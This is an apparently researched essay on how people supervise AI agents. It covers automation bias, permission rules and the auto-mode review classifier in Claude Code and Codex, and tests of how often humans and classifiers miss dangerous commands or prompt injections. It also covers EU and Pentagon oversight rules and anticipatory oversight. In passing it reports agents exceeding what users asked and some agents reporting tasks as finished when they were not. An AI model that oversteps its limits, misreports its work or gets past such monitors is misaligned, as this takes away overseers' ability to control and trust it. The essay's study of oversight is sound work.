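The trial shows that doctors can fail to catch wrong advice from AI even when they know that AI makes mistakes. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the benefit the other group got from correct answers.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 46%.

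So even the best group was wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the X-ray itself and not just a symbol on a screen. Those radiologists had also learned to read X-rays before they had an AI to suggest the answer. Bainbridge's worry about relying on older skills applies to their successors, who may have seen the machine's suggestions from their first day at work.

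## How do people supervise AI agents at work today?

The best data come from programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's interface for outside developers, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic makes the Claude language models and Claude Code, a *coding agent*. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or needs to ask a question. Software is unusually easy to check by running it, so supervision in law or medicine may develop differently.

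For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise the agents. The diagrams resemble Sheridan's five functions, perhaps partly because the researchers showed participants his list first. But the developers combined planning with the initial teaching, since a written plan also serves as the agent's instructions. Learning often means editing a file that the agent will read next time. Developers also described waiting as a separate stage, in which they leave the agent running and do something else. One said he might watch YouTube, and some supervise another agent.

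### The controls in Claude Code and Codex

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). This was management by consent for nearly everything the agent did. Developers could relax or tighten it with rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes these as "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules that can apply to particular tools, commands, file locations or websites.

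The table lists the main controls, with the nearest equivalent in older systems:

| Control | Effect | Older equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | Matching actions run without a prompt | Positive authorisation in KAoS |
| Ask rule | Matching actions wait for the developer's approval | Permission requirement |
| Deny rule | Matching actions never run | Negative authorisation in KAoS |
| Plan approval | The agent presents a plan and waits for the developer to accept it | Permission requirement for a whole plan |
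| Interruption | The developer stops or redirects the agent while it works | Intervening, in Sheridan's list |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment limits what the agent can reach | Enforcement point outside the agent |
| Automatic review | A second model allows or blocks each action | Enforcement point that relies on a model's judgement |
| Written instructions | The agent reads them at the start of its work | Strategy preference, without enforcement |

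Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar controls. Yan lists approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox run by the operating system. Codex also has an Auto-review mode, in which a model checks actions, and a Full Access mode, which roughly corresponds to a Claude Code setting that skips permission checks.

Ask rules and plan approval are the only permission requirements in TRAC's sense, because nothing else makes the agent wait for a person. Claude Code also sometimes offers the developer a choice between approaches, which looks like consultation, but the model determines when this happens, not a policy.

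Ask rules are also cruder than TRAC's permission requirements, which could depend on the agent's goals and beliefs. Developers often put such conditions in a file of written instructions called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules in these files. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, according to an automatic classifier, and a check by human annotators suggested that the true share is lower. For example, permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. Compliance with rules that the controls can't enforce depends on the model, as with any prompt. This may be why developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had little control over their agents even after setting limits in advance.

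### More monitoring, or less control?

Anthropic published a study of Claude Code usage in February 2026, when the tool still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts.

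Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. With experience, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and the extra interruptions suggest "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene.

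That figure alone doesn't show how closely users monitor agents, because an attentive supervisor wouldn't interrupt an agent that was doing well. There are other reasons to doubt that interruptions measure monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In its sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% occurred because the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

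Users could also interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, reports about 5 actions per prompt when the user seems to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seems to be an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns were longer by the same proportion, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

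The most experienced users may not be typical either. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

Independent studies find evidence that people monitor agents and that some relax their oversight over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes. A third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

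Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, which supports the view that developers had loosened their control. Surprisingly, so did those who knew of security or privacy incidents. Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an action such as deleting data may leave no trace in the code. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior.

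The studies suggest that many developers now concentrate on the plan and the finished work and pay less attention to the steps between. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Supervisory control was meant to let people work this way, but doing so becomes risky when a step causes harm that they can't undo at the review.

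### Why people stop reading the prompts

Frequent permission requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests without much thought because they have already approved so many. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the goal of working faster. Fewer than half of respondents said they read requests carefully, and about a fifth said they approve by default.

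Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 99% were safe and useful. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. This suggests that people still exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. However, a developer may reject a plan just to improve it, and a routine command leaves less to improve.

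People's settings are better evidence that they want to avoid prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, often one that permitted almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action, and some involved both. The reports can't show how often such incidents happen, since nobody knows how many sessions ran without one.

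Better approval prompts might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user little about its effects. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 proposals and five commercial agents. It concludes that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model that reviews actions automatically, which users may have little or no control over.

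### How automatic review works

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a proposed action:

1. If the action can't change anything, such as reading a file, or if a narrow allow rule covers it, it runs immediately.
2. If it edits a file inside the project folder, it also runs, because the developer can review the edit later using a record of changes.
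3. Anything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block it. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model examines the action again more carefully before deciding.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders and weakening security. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach.

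After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to the developer. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program stops. Friday used a similar transfer-of-control strategy, but it eventually made the decision itself if nobody answered.

The second check trades one kind of error for another. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

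| | Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | Unwanted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In the same article, Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

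### The test with 1,053 people

In its August announcement, Anthropic argues that most people don't review carefully. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, telling them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

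The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other let through, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

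If the 1,053 testers had acted as a second check after the classifier, they would have caught only six more commands, so their review would have added little, at least under these conditions.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain some of this drop, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because even if the testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

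The paid testers may have read less carefully than developers whose own files are at risk, because the test environment contained nothing of value to them. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which was independent of the companies. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

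The two results aren't directly comparable, since a lounge pass is less dangerous than a destructive command and some participants may have wanted the pass. But Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third described actions they might want to refuse, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones. Human review can therefore do much better than 13.6%, but coding agents used to create nearly the worst conditions for it.

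### False alarms and other evidence

A reviewer that blocked everything would catch all 1,053 dangerous commands, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the classifier or the human reviewers. The older test suggests a rate of 0.4% for the classifier. People refuse only 3% of prompts in everyday use, so they can't be raising many false alarms either. These figures come from different sets of actions, but they make it unlikely that the classifier did so well by blocking indiscriminately.

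If danger is rare, many of the classifier's blocks may be mistakes, as with Patriot's warnings. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), then at the error rates from the older test, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones in every 100,000. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent can usually try something else, whereas a person who received 400 false alarms might soon ignore them.

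Anthropic gives three further kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. For one, it analyzed real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow this advice, manually approved sessions are riskier to begin with.

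Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Apollo had withheld. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The separate test set shows that the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. This difference may reflect the models more than the reviewers. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so automatic review had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex results are better evidence that review helps, because the success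 rate was 19.03% in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

Anthropic paid for these tests of its own product and benefits when customers let agents run longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with human reviewers.

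### Supervising the reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default on three individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions run from a script or configured for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode.

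The change increases neglect time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If a developer used to answer a prompt every minute and spent 15 seconds on each, the number of agents they could supervise would rise from 5 to 37 under the fan-out formula. In practice, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four at once. Answering prompts was only part of his work, and he still has to read what the agents produce. He also left one agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., presumably with nobody monitoring it.

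The classifier is itself an automatic system that someone has to supervise. A developer sees the actions it blocks and can notice a false alarm. But if it wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears, and the developer may learn of the mistake only from the damage. Vigilance experiments suggest that people will check less as the classifier proves reliable. The classifier and the agent it checks are also both Claude models, so they could misunderstand a request in the same way.

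Referring doubtful cases to a person doesn't fully solve this. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and referred ten of the 18 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of those seven, a slightly lower share than the people who reviewed every action themselves.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four types of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

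Developers can still combine automatic review with permission requirements, because auto mode applies their ask and deny rules before it runs the classifier. Claude Code then works much like TRAC, with the classifier as an extra check. The engineers in Vorwerck's stories choose which actions to review themselves. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action himself.

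## Does setting rules in advance count as human oversight?

Engineers who use auto mode decide which of an agent's actions to check, but in some fields the law limits that freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and a US Defense Department directive requires human judgement over autonomous weapons. Both allow machines to take many actions without human approval, so a supervisor might hope to comply by writing good rules in advance.

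### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the oversight requirements, which apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks university applicants is probably high-risk, but one that answers a professor's email probably isn't.

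Suppose a university uses such a ranking agent and an admissions officer oversees it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what the system's provider (the company that develops it) must enable her to do. The examples are invented:

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it is less reliable with foreign school certificates |
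| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be accepting rankings without checking them |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She admits somebody the agent ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts it halfway through, and no application gets lost |

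The article names automation bias but requires only that the officer can stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained in using AI and still accepted flawed advice.

Everything on the list is an ability, so the officer must be able to overrule a ranking, but Article 14 doesn't require her to look at every applicant. The provider and the university also have some latitude, because the oversight only has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

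Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which amounts to a permission requirement with two supervisors. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply in August 2026, but a regulation known as the Omnibus (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed that date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the university's agent, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. If the university starts using the agent before December 2027, Article 14 will cover it only once its design changes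 significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers update agents often, so much depends on what counts as a significant change.

Two phrases in Article 14 make it hard to rely on advance rules alone. People must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", so a rule written last year and never reviewed would hardly be enough. The overseer must also be able to "override or reverse" a system's output. The admissions officer can do this with a ranking, but nobody can reverse the sending of a confidential email. When an agent acts on its own decisions, the overseer may need a chance to override them before it acts.

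### Judgement over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A second version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. According to a summary by the department, now called the Department of War, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

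The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. Commanders might exercise their judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to activate a weapon and what it may attack, and then leaving it to work.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require human involvement in every action. It includes a category of weapons that attack without further intervention, and Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it bans no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Just Security, a publication on national security law, describes three categories: semi-autonomous weapons, which roughly correspond to having a person in the loop; operator-supervised weapons, which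 roughly correspond to having a person on the loop; and fully autonomous weapons. People have to exercise their judgement before they activate a fully autonomous weapon, so limits set in advance are the main form of human control.

The directive also doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network, no matter how little human supervision the agent has.

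CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a revision might curtail human judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, but it's unclear whether the department has issued a new text.

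Congress may put the old wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. A law would therefore make the phrase harder for the Pentagon to drop without making it easier to apply.

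Military doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. At present a person initiates actions, but the principles envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The document also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official didn't say which decisions are critical.

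### The case for acting earlier

The law therefore leaves room for rules set in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents can't be overseen properly without them. They call oversight through such rules *anticipatory oversight*, and contrast it with reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what the agent does.

Their main example is the Secretary Agent, which manages the email of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

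A user who delegates her email to an agent wants to save time, and reviewing every action would defeat that purpose. If the agent handles 40 items an hour and she takes 30 seconds to check each one (invented figures), she would spend 20 minutes of every hour on review. If she were less careful, she would end up clicking "approve" without checking the actions.

She could instead review the agent's work in bulk, perhaps weekly. This takes less effort but comes late. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent turns down meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Because students tend to ask at short notice, over the week it turns down their requests for supervision far more often than anybody else's. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. In a second case, the agent forwards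 an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time because the recipient had a plausible reason to want it. By the time she reviews the week, the confidential work has circulated widely.

The argument that bulk review comes too late is most convincing when the harm is irreversible, as it is with the manuscript. She can't get the manuscript back, but she can still apologise to the students and find time for them next week.

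A middle course is to review only certain kinds of action, as TRAC's permission requirements allowed in 2001. This is compatible with Baum and colleagues' view, because somebody has to choose beforehand which actions need review, and that choice is itself anticipatory. They present anticipatory and reactive oversight as complements, claiming that reacting to an agent works only if someone has already decided what to react to.

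### The Secretary Agent, from rules to review

The process has three phases, which correspond to parts of Sheridan's list of supervisory functions. Planning and teaching come before the agent acts, and learning comes afterwards.

**Specification.** The research leader, whom Baum and colleagues call the *principal*, writes a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content. A first draft might look like this:

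| Content | Example | Nearest older equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and protect existing appointments | The task itself |
| Authorisation boundaries | Never send grant applications outside the group | Authorisations in KAoS |
| Considerations | Unpublished work is confidential; the group's reputation matters | Strategy preferences, loosely |
| Escalation triggers | Ask before answering a journalist about unfinished research | Permission requirements |

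The considerations are the main addition to the older policy languages. They set out what the agent should take into account when no specific rule settles a case, and one can override another. For example, the agent has permission to decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. The principal couldn't have listed every such exception, and Baum and colleagues don't expect her to, but they suggest that she test a draft agenda in simulated runs before relying on it.

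**Action.** The agent then works by itself within the agenda. Its training may incline it to follow the considerations, and software inside or outside the agent can enforce the firmer limits, much as an enforcement point does. Baum and colleagues require some such mechanism because otherwise the agenda would only record what the principal wanted.

On Friday the principal inspects the week's decisions and finds that the agent has declined 20 meetings, 14 of them with students (these figures are also invented). Nothing in the agenda forbade this. She realises that she has a commitment to her students that she never wrote down. Before the next week starts, she adds it to the agenda, along with a trigger that makes the agent ask her before it declines the same student a second time.

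Baum and colleagues describe this as a spiral in which each round brings out something the previous agenda had left implicit. Some checks happen within a working session and others over months. If the principal's job changes, she might have to reconsider the whole agenda.

Inspection is also a review of patterns after the fact, so it faces the same objection that it comes too late. Students the agent turned away in the first week have still lost their meetings. The agenda prevents harms the principal foresaw and makes other harms less likely to recur, but a harm nobody expected still takes just as long to discover. An escalation trigger could catch a trend before Friday, but only if she had thought to measure it.

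### What makes this control?

Baum and colleagues base their claim that this is real control on *meaningful human control*, an idea familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. They use a philosophical account that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, which has two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, the behaviour would be too.
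- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for its conduct.

Neither condition requires anybody to approve individual actions. The principal could test tracking, at least roughly, by running the same week of messages through the agent twice, once with her commitment to students in the agenda and once without it. If the agent turns down the same students both times, it doesn't track that commitment, however well she has worded it.

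An agent can track some reasons and miss others. In an example Baum and colleagues borrow from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons for braking or giving way, yet ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Reasons close to an action are *proximal*, and broader plans and values are *distal*. Approving individual emails mostly tests how an agent responds to proximal reasons. An agenda can state the distal ones, which is why Baum and colleagues think advance rules can give the principal a kind of control that approvals can't.

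Another philosopher, Veluwenkamp, objects that tracking can't always show who is responsible for a system. A system should presumably respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates its user. But some good reasons apply to everybody, so a system that follows them isn't following anyone in particular. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda contains reasons that belong to the principal's roles. Perhaps everyone has some reason to help students, but the principal's role requires her to supervise these particular students. This reply works for a person with a clear job. Baum and colleagues leave for later work the cases where several people share the oversight or the principal is an institution. Those cases probably include many agents in companies.

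The tracing condition is stricter than the Pentagon's wording. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" exercised human judgement in some sense, but he may not have understood what his order would do. If he did not, the tracing condition would require someone else, such as a designer or commander, to bear the responsibility.

### Four failures, and who answers for them

The principal may do all this and still get a bad result. Baum and colleagues name four ways in which the process can break down. The examples here are partly invented:

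| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She doesn't mention supervising students | The principal |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Make time for my students" becomes a keyword filter that misses most of their requests | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while it runs | It forwards a manuscript despite a ban | The provider |
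| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | She skips the Friday review, or the records are unreadable | The principal for a skipped review, the provider for unreadable records |

The categories are useful but may be hard to apply to a language model. Suppose a model is given the instruction "make time for my students" and turns them away anyway. The principal would say the system failed to translate a clear instruction, while the provider would call it a failure of specification because the instruction was too vague. Nobody can look inside the model to see how it interpreted the sentence, so the dispute may have no clear answer.

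Inspection can fail even when the principal is careful. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study of deployed agents in which some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. A principal who read only the agent's summaries would have found nothing wrong. The study catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology can't support it, organisations should postpone using them.

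Harm may also occur without any of the four failures. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way that nothing in the agent's record suggested. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must still answer for the leak by giving reasons, a requirement they call *strict moral answerability*. She can justify herself by showing that the agenda and the agent's conduct were sound, or she can admit a gap and offer an excuse, for instance that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

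The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can't answer for a harm they had no chance to prevent. Kiener replies that the principal did have a chance, when she could take precautions against that general type of harm. This reply is persuasive for leaks of confidential work, since she knew that email can leak even if she couldn't foresee this particular leak. It would be less persuasive for a type of harm that nobody had thought of.

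### Would the agenda satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that it could, for systems that are high-risk. They want an agent's software to have three properties and match them to the abilities in Article 14:

| Property | Meaning | Ability in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability | The principal can express her rules as reasons, with exceptions | Interpreting the output |
| Inspectability | She can compare the agent's conduct with the agenda | Understanding and monitoring the system |
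| Modifiability | Her revisions reliably reach the agent, and soon | Overriding, intervening and stopping, together with external safeguards |

Inspectability fits well, because monitoring for "unexpected performance" can reasonably include watching for patterns across many actions. The other two matches are looser. Articulability concerns what the principal tells the machine, whereas Article 14 is about understanding the machine's output. Modifiability lets her change later decisions, but a stop button has to work immediately. To stop the agent, Baum and colleagues rely on safeguards outside it, such as a tripwire that halts it and calls a person.

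The list has no counterpart to the requirement about automation bias. The omission may be accidental, but it matters because advance rules don't remove the bias. A principal who has written a careful agenda may trust the agent more than she should and check its work less closely on Fridays.

A requirement to oversee a system while it is in use does not necessarily rule out setting rules in advance. Baum and colleagues treat each piece of delegated work as having its own specification and inspection phases, so a principal who revises the agenda every week is overseeing a system in use. Someone who wrote the rules once, before the system started, would have a much weaker claim to be doing so.

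It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for this oversight. Article 14 addresses the provider, while another article requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign competent people to oversee it. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, a university that wrote one to supervise its agent more carefully would take on the provider's duties as well.

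No court has settled these points, because Article 14 doesn't yet apply. Baum and colleagues make a reasonable case that an agenda can form part of compliance, but they don't claim or show that it would be sufficient. Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that, by assuming people can, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility while the overseer gets the blame.

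There is a lot of evidence that people often supervise automated systems poorly. People in flight simulators have missed failures, and doctors have relied on bad advice. People do better when they see few requests and can understand them, but a policy that only requires a person to be present allows both good and poor arrangements.

Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to prove. An agency that couldn't point to a human overseer might have rejected the algorithm, or it might have used it with no oversight, and a survey of policies can't show which. The attitude that worries him does exist, however. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once somebody is checking the AI.

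The overseer is sometimes blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand may have been one.

Advance rules avoid part of Green's criticism. The principal doesn't have to watch a stream of decisions for a rare bad one, a task people do badly. She writes the agenda when she has time to think, and software can enforce some of it. But she still has to inspect the results, and her attention to them can fade when the agent usually does well. Baum and colleagues concede that the process will fail in practice if the principal lacks time and support.

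Writing good rules is also difficult. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who approved actions one at a time. The comparison was imperfect, and the people who set rules had no chance to revise them over several weeks. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that people who supervise an agent badly while it acts will do better by setting rules beforehand.

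Strict answerability could even worsen the problem of blame, since the principal must now answer for harm that wasn't her fault. Baum and colleagues reply that having to explain oneself isn't the same as deserving blame, and that the provider can be fully answerable for a harm without making the principal any less so, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. These replies show that a fair system of answerability is possible, but an employer looking for someone to discipline may still ignore the distinction between answerability and blame. A lone research leader who must explain a leak also has much less power than the company that sold her the agent, and Baum and colleagues leave the question of who pays compensation to the law.

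### Does it only look like control?

Baum and colleagues raise another objection themselves. Anticipatory oversight produces agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions. An organisation could keep all of these up to date and show them to a regulator, and still have no real influence on what its agent does.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, provide some evidence of how this could happen. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one they asked which parts of the system around the agent a reader could clearly make out:

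| Part of the system | Documents in which it was clear |
|---|---|
| How the agent's use of tools is controlled | 40 |
| Monitoring records | 37 |
| Where someone can stop an action before it takes effect | 6 |
| Checks that are independent of the agent | 4 |
| Ways to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| Ways for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

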